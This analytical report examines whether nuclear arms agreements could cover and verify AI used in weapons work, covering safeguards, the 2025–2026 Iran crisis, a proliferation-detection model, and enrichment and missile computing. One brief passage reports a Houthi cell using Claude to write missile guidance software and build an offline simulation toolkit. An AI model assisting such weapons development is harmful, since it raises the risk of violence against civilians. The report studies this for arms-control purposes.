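# Verifying AI used in weapons development under nuclear arms agreements

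## How nuclear agreements are verified and where computing enters weapons work

Nuclear arms agreements are treaties and political deals in which states promise either to build no nuclear weapons or to keep the ones they have within limits. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether they keep those promises. For more than half a century, it has mostly meant monitoring physical things such as uranium and plutonium, the plants that make them, missiles, and bombers. But part of the work of developing a weapon happens on computers, and AI models can now do some scientific calculation and a great deal of programming. Could an agreement also cover the computers and AI models that a state uses to develop weapons, and if so, how would anyone check that the state was complying?

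### Two families of agreement

One family of agreements aims to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Its foundation is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which nearly every state has joined. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, which are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

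Safeguards resemble a bank audit. A state declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it, and records what comes in and goes out. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) weigh and measure the material and compare the results with the records. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what happens around it. Inspectors also wipe surfaces for samples, because work with uranium or plutonium sheds particles that a laboratory can analyse. If the records and measurements disagree, the agency asks the state to explain, and the IAEA's Director General reports to a Board of Governors drawn from 35 countries. Reports on Iran, such as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, also go to the UN Security Council.

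In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, took nearly 1,000 samples, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. All of these methods track substances and places.

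The main weakness of an ordinary safeguards agreement is that inspectors spend most of their time where the state has told them to look. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a weapons programme alongside its declared activities. The IAEA's members responded by drawing up the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that widens what a state must declare and where inspectors can go, including undeclared places. More than 140 states have one in place, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Makes Solving the Iranian Nuclear Challenge Much Harder* (2026). Iran is not implementing one. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, has written that until it does, the agency cannot give "credible assurance about the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities" there. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours negotiated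 limits, worries that a new US nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia, which requires no Additional Protocol, gives Iran a reason to refuse one.

The 2015 Iran deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), is a similar agreement. Iran accepted limits on enrichment and closer inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. Section T of the deal also banned or restricted activities useful for designing a nuclear explosive, including computer modelling. The United States withdrew in 2018. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) calls the deal effective and verifiable, and says Iran was complying when the United States left. *A New Baseline to Prevent a Nuclear Iran* (Ruhe, 2026), written for JINSA, a think tank that argues for a hard line on Tehran, objects that the deal closed off questions about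 Iran's past weapons work without answering them. These judgements are compatible, because a deal can work well on enrichment without resolving questions about past weapons work.

The other kind of agreement limits existing arsenals. The last one between the United States and Russia was New START, signed in 2010. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data on their forces, notified each other of changes, and could each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year to check the declared numbers for a given missile or base. Both sides already knew how to build the weapons, and the treaty let them modernise their arsenals and did not limit what their weapons laboratories computed.

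### Why inspectors watch material

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither occurs naturally in usable form. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, so a state has to raise that share by enrichment, which usually means feeding uranium gas through a long series of fast-spinning centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a separate plant has to extract it from the spent fuel. Either way, the state needs years of work, big installations that satellites can photograph, and specialised equipment that few suppliers make and customs officers can intercept.

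Enriched uranium can also be measured, so negotiators can set limits on it and inspectors can look for it. Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA. The news service JNS reported that this would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

Weaponization, the work of turning nuclear material into a usable weapon, is harder to detect than producing the material. Much of it can be done in small laboratories and workshops by people whose skills have ordinary civilian uses, and a good part of it requires no nuclear material. The designers of safeguards therefore focused on obtaining the material, the step that is hardest to hide. If inspectors can keep a state from obtaining it, the state can't build a bomb, even if they never find the laboratory where the weaponization work is done.

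Iran shows the drawback of that arrangement. Ruhe points out that during the JCPOA talks, inspectors regularly visited most enrichment activities, while Tehran obstructed the IAEA's inquiries into its past weaponization work. In 2018 Israeli agents seized an archive of Iranian documents. The IAEA followed up leads from it, and in 2019 and 2020 found man-made uranium particles at sites it suspected of hosting undeclared weapons research. Ruhe infers that Iran dispersed its weapons project after 2003 and kept it going, and that the project may be further along than outsiders assumed. The particles support the narrower conclusion that someone had handled undeclared uranium at those sites. Iran denies ever seeking a weapon.

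Agents stole documents and inspectors collected uranium particles in wipe samples, and this evidence exposed the episode. Inspectors would have found no particles at a site where people had only run calculations.

Controls on material also have gaps. Centrifuges can be moved, and *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the IAEA has warned for years that it cannot account for all of Iran's. The agency lists Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz, as a centrifuge assembly facility, but no inspector has ever been inside. In July 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Iran may have moved thousands of centrifuges there after the 2025 war. Iran says no nuclear activity takes place at the site. Software will be harder for inspectors to track than centrifuges.

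In its assessment of the Iran talks, the Arms Control Association proposes judging an agreement by whether its limits significantly lengthen the time a state would need to build a bomb, and whether verification would catch a violation quickly enough for other governments to respond. Both tests concern time, most of which comes from limits on material. The rest depends on how long weaponization takes, which is partly a matter of calculation.

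### Where computing comes in

Three computing tasks are relevant to weapons work. Enrichment modelling calculates how individual centrifuges and whole chains of them will perform, so that engineers can make more design choices before building. Missile trajectory and guidance work calculates a missile's path and the corrections that keep it on course. Weapons simulation calculates, without a test explosion, whether and how well a nuclear explosive would work.

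Existing law treats the three tasks differently. Enrichment is lawful under the NPT if it is peaceful and under safeguards, and companies that make reactor fuel routinely model it. The NPT does not restrict missiles, and anyone who launches satellites needs trajectory calculations. A state without nuclear weapons has far fewer innocent reasons to simulate a nuclear explosive, though some of the physics also has civilian uses. Dual use, meaning that the same work has both civilian and weapons applications, is therefore a bigger problem for the first two tasks than for the third.

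"AI" can also mean different kinds of programs that could be running on the computer. The differences are easier to see in a harmless field such as weather forecasting.

A conventional physics simulation of the weather starts from equations for how air, heat and moisture behave. Programmers write these equations into software, and the computer solves them in small time steps to forecast tomorrow's weather, without using AI. Scientists have used this method since the 1940s, and it is what most people in the weapons field have meant by computer modelling.

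Developers can also train an AI model on the results of many such simulations, or on long records of real weather, to predict the outcome directly from the starting conditions. Engineers call this kind of model a surrogate or an emulator. It imitates the results of the equations without solving them, and can give an answer in a small fraction of the time. It is reliable only for cases fairly similar to those it trained on, so developers need good data before training and somebody has to check unusual answers afterwards.

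A general language model, the kind behind a chatbot or a coding assistant, can help with forecasting in a different way. It can explain the research literature, write the simulation program, find mistakes in it, or set up the training of a surrogate. Afterward, the user may have a conventional simulation that runs without AI.

An inspector would look for different evidence of each method. A conventional simulation leaves source code, input files, results, and perhaps a log of the jobs that the computer ran. A surrogate leaves those traces wherever its training data came from, and adds the data itself, a training run and a file of learned numbers. With a language model, the main trace is the record of what the user asked for, which a company that hosts the model may hold. If the user has an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on their own machines without the developer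 seeing, the only record may be on the user's own disks, if the user kept one. A rule against "AI" alone would therefore miss conventional simulation, the oldest of the three methods, as well as any ordinary program that an AI model had written.

Inspectors can also rely on the fact that a bomb requires a minimum amount of material such as uranium. Compute, meaning computing power counted in operations or in chips and the time they run, has no comparable minimum that separates states that can design a weapon from those that cannot. The physicists who designed the first nuclear weapons in the 1940s used mechanical calculators and punched-card machines. More compute lets designers examine more possibilities and be more confident in their results, and training a large AI model requires a great deal of it. But any proposal to control chips like fissile material must first address the lack of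 a minimum for weapon design.

### Two subjects that are easily confused with this one

Much of the public argument about AI and nuclear weapons concerns command and control, where a machine might advise on, or even make, the decision to launch. In May 2026, ahead of an NPT review conference, the Trump administration reaffirmed that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*. Russia commented on human control of AI-equipped weapons in a submission to the United Nations in December 2024, though it has generally acted independently on regulating military AI. Such commitments govern the use of existing weapons, so a government could honour them and still use AI to help design its next warhead.

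AI can also be a tool for inspectors. Experts who spoke to Defense One for *If Iran accepts new inspections, can the US even make them work?* (2026) mentioned it along with better satellite imagery and open-source intelligence, and added that nothing replaces on-site inspection. This report covers the harder case, in which inspectors examine the AI itself.

### Where things stand in December 2026

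Both families of agreements are in trouble. On-site inspections under New START stopped in 2020, during the pandemic, and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein observed that week, in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), that the expiry left the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on strategic arms for the first time in decades. They also mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that ended in August with nothing to replace the treaty. According to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Moscow had offered to keep to the old limits and Washington had declined.

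US Secretary of State Marco Rubio has called for a new era of arms control that includes China, but the United States is not yet negotiating with Russia or China. On 19 November Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and announced "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this useful but woefully insufficient. The three countries have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results on arms control.

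Iran's case is worse because inspectors have also lost access. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a much wider war. An April strike hit Sharif University in Tehran. Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April and, in June, a memorandum of understanding named after Islamabad.

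*Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the presidents of the United States and Iran signed the memorandum on 17 June. Iran reaffirmed that it would never procure or develop nuclear weapons, and the United States promised to end its sanctions. The parties agreed that Iran's enriched uranium would at a minimum be diluted on site under IAEA supervision. They left enrichment and the other nuclear questions to a final deal, to be reached within 60 days. So even this most recent text was specific about nuclear material but left how to check weapons research for later.

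Fighting resumed within two weeks. After Iran attacked three tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, Trump declared the ceasefire deal "over" and US forces struck around 90 targets in one night, according to Alliance News' *Opening Strait of Hormuz to shipping is "priority" for UK government*. On 18 July an Iranian deputy foreign minister announced that Tehran had suspended all its commitments, saying Washington had broken its own first, according to ProPakistani's *Iran Suspends Islamabad MoU* (2026). The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a deal. On 5 December the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told a conference in Qatar that the memorandum could still be a basis for talks if the Americans were serious, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The same day an Iranian naval commander vowed to break the US blockade.

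The IAEA has had no access to the bombed sites for a year and a half. Grossi told the Board in November that the agency's only inspections in Iran in the most recent quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, and the highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, Reuters). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replies that holding Iran responsible amounts to blaming the victim of the attacks, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, 2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*). The agency is also short of money. In June, Grossi put its overdue contributions at €250 million and warned that it might miss its payroll, Defense One reported.

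None of the agreements described here now verifies AI used in weapons work. NPT safeguards track nuclear material. The Additional Protocol comes a little closer because states must declare some nuclear fuel cycle research even when it involves no nuclear material, and this might include an enrichment project with a modelling component. But it exempts theoretical research and has no procedure for examining an AI model or the computer it runs on. New START counted missiles, bombers and warheads, and it has lapsed. Section T did name computer modelling, but nobody is now carrying out the deal that contains it. Two governments could in principle have an unpublished arrangement, though the present state of talks makes that seem unlikely.

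## Deciding whether a nuclear agreement should cover AI at all

Negotiators have to decide whether a nuclear agreement should cover AI before anyone can draft a rule on it. The most sweeping argument for including it is that nobody can separate a nuclear programme from the rest of a country's technology, and that treating the two as separable is a category error, meaning a mistake about what kind of thing something is.

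### The category-error argument

Nobody seems to have published the argument under that name. The version below is reconstructed from writers who come close to it.

1. The capability to build a nuclear weapon lies in knowledge and tools as well as in material.
2. Many of those tools are now general-purpose. Companies, universities and weapons laboratories can use the same computers, design software and AI models.
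3. Negotiators who count only centrifuges and uranium therefore misdescribe what they are limiting. They mistake one part of a country's technology for a self-contained programme.

The closest published wording is in a commentary from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, marking eighty years since Hiroshima. It says nuclear risk "now extends through algorithms, sensors, and code". It proposes better inspection tools and a shared vocabulary among inspectors, companies and governments, which is well short of a wider treaty.

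Premise 1 is hardly controversial. The 2015 Iran deal included Section T because its drafters accepted that premise. *Negotiating On Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post, reports that Matthew Sharp and Nate Swanson have since argued in *Foreign Affairs* that a new deal must also monitor activities associated with making a weapon. The post adds that this would be more difficult and perhaps impossible. Sharp's crude calculations in *Coming Up Short*, a post in the newsletter Strategic Simplicity, help explain why he and Swanson want more. The 2015 limits were designed around the time Iran would need to produce the material for one weapon. Today, even a deal that removed all of Iran's stocks and all its installed centrifuges would add less to that time than the 2015 deal did. If limits on material add less time than before, the time a state needs for the rest of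 the work matters more.

Premise 2 is also mostly right. *AI and atoms* (He and Degtyarev, 2023) surveyed industrial AI and found three broad uses: spotting faults in machinery, tuning a process or design, and discovering new methods. Firms already use such tools to route delivery fleets and lay out computer chips, and the same techniques would work for producing nuclear material if the operator had the data. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* explains that open-weight models can also be used privately, since they can run offline.

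But a person can accept premise 2 and reach the opposite conclusion. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* starts from the fact that AI is general-purpose and concludes that nuclear-style control of it is conceptually flawed, because it inflates expectations of what governments can do to stop models from spreading. So the argument also needs a reason to think that monitoring nuclear material will stop working.

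### Allison and Herzog's model

That reason comes from two political scientists, David Allison and Stephen Herzog. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe a race between two groups of technologies. Proliferation-enabling technologies help a state to build a bomb or hide the work, and include AI, 3D printing and modelling software. Detection-enhancing technologies, such as better satellites, sensors and automated analysis of trade records, help others to find it. Each group gets a score, and the difference between the scores is the Relative Advantage Index:

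RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P(t) is a proliferator's capability to evade detection after t years, and D(t) is the rest of the world's capability to detect. A negative index means the detectors are ahead. The scores for 2025 are P = 20 and D = 50, so the index starts at −30. Allison and Herzog chose these unitless scores to reflect a broad view among specialists that detection currently has a comfortable lead.

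The two scores grow in different ways. Companies develop enabling technologies for commercial reasons, so P rises along a logistic curve, an S-shape that climbs quickly and then flattens towards a ceiling, here set at 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate g takes three values. In "Limited AI" it is 0.23 a year, which doubles the score in about 36 months at first, roughly the pace at which 3D printing spread. In "Disruptive AI" it is 0.33, which doubles the score in 25 months, close to Moore's law for computer chips. In "Transformative AI" it is 1.19, which doubles the score in seven months and reflects an estimate of how fast some AI capabilities have been growing.

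Detection improves in steps, because governments have tended to upgrade it after a crisis, as they did with the Additional Protocol after Iraq. D rises by 5 points in year 3 and by 4 in year 7. In the article's "moonshot" alternative, governments invest early and heavily, and D rises by 12 points in year 1 and by 10 in each of years 3 and 6.

A further formula turns the gap into a chance of catching a secret programme:

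Probability of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

When the detectors are well ahead, they almost always succeed. When they are far behind, they still succeed one time in ten. The moonshot also sharpens the curve, replacing 0.4 with 0.6. (The article prints this relationship twice with opposite signs. The version given here is the one that fits the results.)

The last input is how often states try. Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 attempts a year worldwide, or one every twenty years. They give about ten technically advanced states each a 0.5 per cent chance a year, and check the result against the secret programmes uncovered since 1991. In some runs they add "opportunism", which means that more states try as the index climbs past 40, raising the rate up to fourfold.

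The table shows the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years, with the probability of at least one in brackets.

| Scenario | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.17 (16%) | 0.003 (0.3%) | 0.17 (16%) | 0.003 (0.3%) |
| Disruptive AI | 0.26 (23%) | 0.13 (12%) | 0.36 (30%) | 0.13 (12%) |
| Transformative AI | 0.40 (33%) | 0.39 (32%) | 1.44 (76%) | 0.90 (59%) |

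In the Limited AI scenario, enabling technologies overtake ordinary detection after a little over six years, but a moonshot keeps detection ahead for the whole decade. In Transformative AI, a moonshot hardly helps unless there is opportunism, and even then it leaves a 59 per cent chance of an undetected secret programme. Allison and Herzog conclude that detection may not be enough once enabling technologies grow this fast. Governments would gain more by governing the technologies themselves, through export controls or limits on releasing model weights, and by reducing states' reasons to want a bomb.

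The article presents the index as a way to structure thinking, not as a prediction. Negotiators can use a model like this, with assumed inputs, to see what follows from the assumptions and which of them matter most. They can't use it as evidence that AI is making secret programmes easier to hide, because the modellers chose how fast that happens. The seven-month doubling describes AI capabilities in general. Nobody has measured whether a state's ability to hide a weapons programme doubles at anything like that rate, and there is good reason to doubt it, since an AI model can write software in an afternoon but can't make an enrichment plant smaller. The best models are already well past the level of a capable graduate student, where the Limited AI scenario has them stall, but that doesn't settle which growth rate applies to hiding a plant.

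The model's assumptions also nearly guarantee the headline result. The enabling score can reach 120, while the most generous detection programme stops at 82, so fast growth is bound to push the score past detection. Without opportunism, the formula can't yield more than 0.45 undetected attempts in a decade, and Transformative AI, at 0.40, is already near that limit. The model has no term for governance, including how far export controls would slow the growth or what they would cost, so the case for them depends on ruling out the alternatives. One of the robustness claims also looks wrong. The article says that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, but by its own formula the risk would fall by about 6 per cent.

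Still, if tools for hiding improve steadily while inspectors improve only after each scandal, the inspectors' lead will shrink, and investing early will be worth much more than investing late.

### Objections and replies

One counterargument is that AI doesn't remove the need for uranium or plutonium. A building full of centrifuges gives off the same heat no matter who designed them or how good the software was. Montgomery (2025) writes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that heat probably revealed Kangson, a covert North Korean enrichment site. Allison and Herzog concede that physics and the supply of material strictly limit what AI can do.

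A defender of wider scope can answer that material is visible only while someone is monitoring it. Experts told Defense One that inspectors in Iran would have to start again without a reliable count of either material or centrifuges. If material is already missing from the accounts, inspectors can still try to detect the weaponization work. That is a fair point, but an agency that has lost count of the centrifuges also has little staff time to spare for software. The objection to wider scope is a good reason to put material first, but it doesn't show that an agreement should leave computing out.

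A more political worry is that each added subject gives someone a reason to leave the talks. In February 2026 Rubio said talks with Iran had to cover its ballistic missiles, its support for armed groups and its treatment of its own people (Manara Magazine, 2026). Iran called its missile programme a red line. Defense Priorities' *Why Iran talks should deal only with nuclear issues* (2026), from a think tank that favours a restrained US foreign policy, described insisting on the full list as a recipe for failure. Talks were still going on when the war began later that month, so it is unclear whether the long agenda would have made them fail.

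AI adds its own difficulty because it is so easy to discuss in general terms. In *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Rand (2024) warned that overly general talk about AI could undermine agreement on reducing nuclear risks. She points to issue linkage, where a dispute on one subject blocks progress on another. Russia, for instance, has repeatedly refused arms control talks, saying it can't separate them from the war in Ukraine.

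Negotiators should keep the clause narrow. Guidelines from the Washington Institute, which studies US policy in the Middle East, address the same dilemma over Iran's missiles. Tehran would probably reject wide limits, but leaving missiles out would preserve a blind spot. The guidelines set aside Iran's regional allies and domestic repression but keep missile provisions that concern carrying a nuclear weapon. Negotiators could likewise cover computing only where it serves weapons work. Iran accepted roughly that kind of rule in Section T. Rand's warning is a good reason to avoid a chapter on "AI", but it applies much less to a sentence about simulating nuclear explosives.

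The NPT recognises its members' right to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, but states disagree about whether this includes enrichment. The dispute is bitter because the technology that makes reactor fuel can also make weapons material, as the Arms Control Association's *Israel's Illegal, Counterproductive Attacks Make a Nuclear-Armed Iran More Likely* explains. In June 2026 Iran's official news agency said Tehran would seek to write its right to enrich into any final agreement, according to AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*. A government that insists on this right will not readily open its universities' computers to inspection.

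The legal objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. A state that has promised not to make a nuclear explosive would have trouble using the treaty to object to a rule on weapons simulation. Negotiators could ask a state to declare its enrichment modelling but would struggle to justify a ban.

### Do states manage to use new tools?

Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, doubts the premise of this argument. He expects new technologies to have only a small net effect, over time, on how many states get the bomb. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages. A state first gets access to the technology (diffusion), then puts it to use (adoption), then fits it into the rest of its programme (integration), and meanwhile other states react (stabilization). Programmes fail at every stage. Instructions leave out tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn only by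 practice. Complicated equipment leads to more mistakes, which go unnoticed in badly run programmes. Other governments tighten export controls, spy on the programmes and sabotage them.

His main case is A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who stole centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans sped up the spread of nuclear weapons less than might be expected, because Urenco had already abandoned the design, and the plans were incomplete and didn't explain the designers' choices. By one estimate that Montgomery cites, Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that developed simpler ones of their own took two on average. Iran knew that the design was poor but couldn't test its first centrifuge of a new type until 2009. Khan's customers also used the same parts, which helped intelligence agencies track them.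 By 2000 the United States and Britain knew about the shipments to Libya, and in 2003 they intercepted a ship whose cargo they had tracked from the factory. North Korea did better, because it picked a superior design and made the parts at home, but its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges played no part in it.

Allison and Herzog reply that, unlike with centrifuges, a state is likely to have people who already know how to work with AI, because businesses everywhere use it. They draw a comparison with Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the country's military drone operations. A language model may also supply some of the tacit knowledge that Khan's blueprints lacked.

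Neither side has the evidence to settle this. Montgomery's detailed history concerns hardware, and he mostly discusses AI as a way to find secret programmes. The claim that language models can replace tacit knowledge is still a forecast for nuclear work. One recent case outside the nuclear field gives each side a little support. A weapons engineering cell in Houthi-held Yemen used Anthropic's model Claude to develop guidance software, according to the Washington Institute, which cites Anthropic's threat report. The group's rocket test apparently failed, much as Montgomery would expect. But the group was small and had adopted Claude without the support of a large institution. It also used Claude to investigate the failure, and built an offline simulation toolkit that would keep working after it lost access to the model.

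Montgomery's argument weakens the case for covering AI urgently more than the case for covering it at all. Inspectors would want to know about a weapons simulation even if its developers were making slow progress, because it would be evidence of what they intended.

### A blurred boundary can still be useful

Most of these objections dispute the conclusions people want to draw from the category-error argument, not its premises. The argument shows, at most, that no clean line divides a nuclear programme from the rest of a country's technology. That doesn't mean a line is useless to inspectors. A speed limit is useful even though speed is only one of the things that make driving dangerous, and setting one is not a category error. Limits on uranium work in the same way, and negotiators could set them without believing that uranium was the whole programme.

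Enrichment is itself a blurred case, but safeguards still work there because the parties can specify a level and a quantity. Similarly, a missile just under a range limit differs little physically from one just over it, yet the Washington Institute's *Nuclear Talks and Iran's Missile Program* proposes holding Iran to the threshold that exporting countries already use, and offers the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a model for checking compliance.

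AI has no such number yet. AI Frontiers notes that a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, whereas the strategic value of AI comes in degrees. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) considers agreements to limit AI in nuclear settings unlikely because verifying them would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. Olli Heinonen, who spent 27 years at the IAEA, similarly called some items in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal "extremely difficult to verify" (Sherman, *Former IAEA Official*).

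These are serious warnings about rules on AI as such. But a rule can also be based on purpose, and inspectors can then look beyond the computer to who did the work, what they bought, whom they worked for and how they explain it. States can also help make their purpose clear. In work on 3D printing published by the Carnegie Endowment (2019), Tristan Volpe asked how easily outsiders can distinguish peaceful from military uses of a technology. Montgomery concludes from this work that a state can signal civilian intent by accepting intrusive monitoring or by staying dependent on foreign suppliers. The boundary between peaceful and military use is probably useless to an inspector for most everyday uses of AI, but it is only blurred for simulating a nuclear explosive.

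### One agreement, export controls or a parallel accord

A negotiator has three main ways to deal with AI, and can combine them.

The case for covering AI in a nuclear agreement is that the bargaining power and the inspectors are already there. A state that wants sanctions lifted has a reason to accept a clause it dislikes, and negotiators can specify in the same text who may ask questions and what happens if nobody answers. It also matters that these terms are written down. When critics called the June 2026 memorandum with Iran vague, an unnamed US official replied that the two sides' understandings counted for more than the document. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary answered that Iran might or might not comply with written provisions but would almost certainly ignore unwritten ones. The arguments against inclusion are that it could put the talks at risk and that the technology changes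 quickly. Allison and Herzog worry that treaties lock in methods that soon become obsolete, and suggest standing technical bodies with the power to revise them.

Suppliers can impose export controls without the other state's consent, so this option needs no agreement with that state. He and Degtyarev favour it. They would control transfers of sensitive production data and of computing infrastructure such as AI chips and supercomputers, but not algorithms, which anyone can get and governments can't realistically monitor. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, could host the discussion. There is some precedent for this, as participants in a Stanley Center workshop on 3D printing found that export-control bodies had acted early, when the risks were mostly theoretical. Allison and Herzog go further and want controls to reach open-weight models, but a supplier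 can't recall a file that people have already downloaded. More generally, export controls slow what a state can buy but give inspectors no right to see what it does with what it has. Montgomery also cautions that controls may reveal which equipment is worth having.

A parallel accord would cover AI in an agreement separate from the nuclear one. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that rebuilding the treaties of the superpower era is unlikely to work with three nuclear "peers", and that cooperation where AI and nuclear weapons meet is more promising. European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* urged members of the existing forum, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), to take up the subject at their 2026 review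 conference. The conference "failed to address the nexus between AI and nuclear weapons", according to Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

The best-known success outside the treaties is the November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, recorded in a later update to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). However, the statement concerns launching weapons and provides for no inspections. Separate talks among experts could still help prepare for a later agreement. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) proposes an expert exchange on verification and advises starting the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. The drawback of a separate accord is that it offers no sanctions relief, and the states most likely to sign one already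 have nuclear weapons.

A deal with a country like Iran should probably combine strict limits on nuclear material, a short clause on computing used for weaponization, and export controls on equipment the country doesn't yet have. Broader AI issues can go to separate talks, so that a stalemate there would not delay the limits on uranium. The computing clause is worth negotiating even if inspectors would rarely catch a violation. Without it, an inspector who found a weapons simulation would have to argue about whether the NPT's ban on manufacturing nuclear weapons also covers simulating them.

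## Choosing which uses of AI to cover

An inspectorate with a small staff can't examine every computer on which somebody might model a centrifuge, a missile or a bomb, so negotiators have to choose which uses of AI to cover. They should consider whether a use would speed up a weapons programme, which it won't if a slower physical step is holding the programme back. They should also consider how much an inspector would learn from finding it, which is little if thousands of engineers do the same calculation for innocent reasons.

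### Enrichment modelling

AI has a modest record in enrichment, and most of it is indirect. The clearest case that He and Degtyarev cite dates from 2002, when Migliavacca and colleagues used an optimisation method to choose the dimensions of one part of a uranium centrifuge. Most of the other examples come from civilian industry, where neural networks (programs that learn patterns from data) adjust ordinary centrifuges as they run and give early warning of failing pumps. He and Degtyarev also considered whether AI might discover new ways to separate isotopes, but in 2023 they found few industrial applications that were ready to adopt. Since then, no company or government appears to have published a test of how much a current AI model helps with enrichment.

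A program that recognises a failing centrifuge has to learn from the records of many centrifuges, including some that failed. A state gets those records by running centrifuges for years, so this kind of AI will probably help an experienced enricher such as Iran run its plants a little better before it helps anyone build a first one.

Suppose, for illustration, that better modelling raises the output of every centrifuge by 10 per cent. An operator would then need about 909 improved machines (1,000 ÷ 1.1) to match the yearly output of 1,000 old ones.

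The state saves 91 centrifuges but still has to make or buy the other 909, house them, and supply them with power and uranium gas. If it installs all 1,000 improved machines instead, it finishes a year's work in 332 days, about a month early. That month matters to a diplomat estimating how soon the state could have a bomb, but the plant is no easier to hide. To do the same job with 100 machines, the state would need each one to produce ten times as much. How fast a centrifuge can spin before it breaks depends on its materials and how precisely it was built, and better software can't remove those limits.

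Modelling could save more time before the plant opens. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan needed about six years to get a copied centrifuge design working. If good software had let its engineers skip a year of failed prototypes, they would have gained far more than a month. This is the best argument for taking enrichment software seriously, but it is a guess, because nobody has published a measurement of how much AI shortens centrifuge development. Engineers would also still have to build and spin prototypes.

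Inspectors can measure most of what they want to know about enrichment at the plant, for example by counting centrifuges and taking samples, so a computer model of the same plant adds little. But if engineers have simulated a new type of centrifuge, or a chain of machines that matches no declared plant, inspectors have good reason to ask where it is. An agreement could therefore require a state to declare its computer work on new centrifuge types but not its routine modelling.

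### Missile trajectory and guidance

Missile calculations need little computing power. A simple trajectory program divides a missile's flight into about 100,000 time steps. If each step takes 1,000 arithmetic operations, the whole flight takes 10^8. A laptop that does 10^11 operations a second can simulate one flight in a thousandth of a second, and a million variants, each with a slightly different launch angle or wind, in about 17 minutes.

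Companies use 10^26 operations or more to train a leading AI model, a trillion times as many as the laptop needs for all million flights. Missile engineers may want a more detailed flight model, but if each flight took a thousand times as much computing, the laptop would still finish the million variants in less than twelve days. An inspector can't find this work by looking for big computers, and a treaty limit on large training runs wouldn't cover it.

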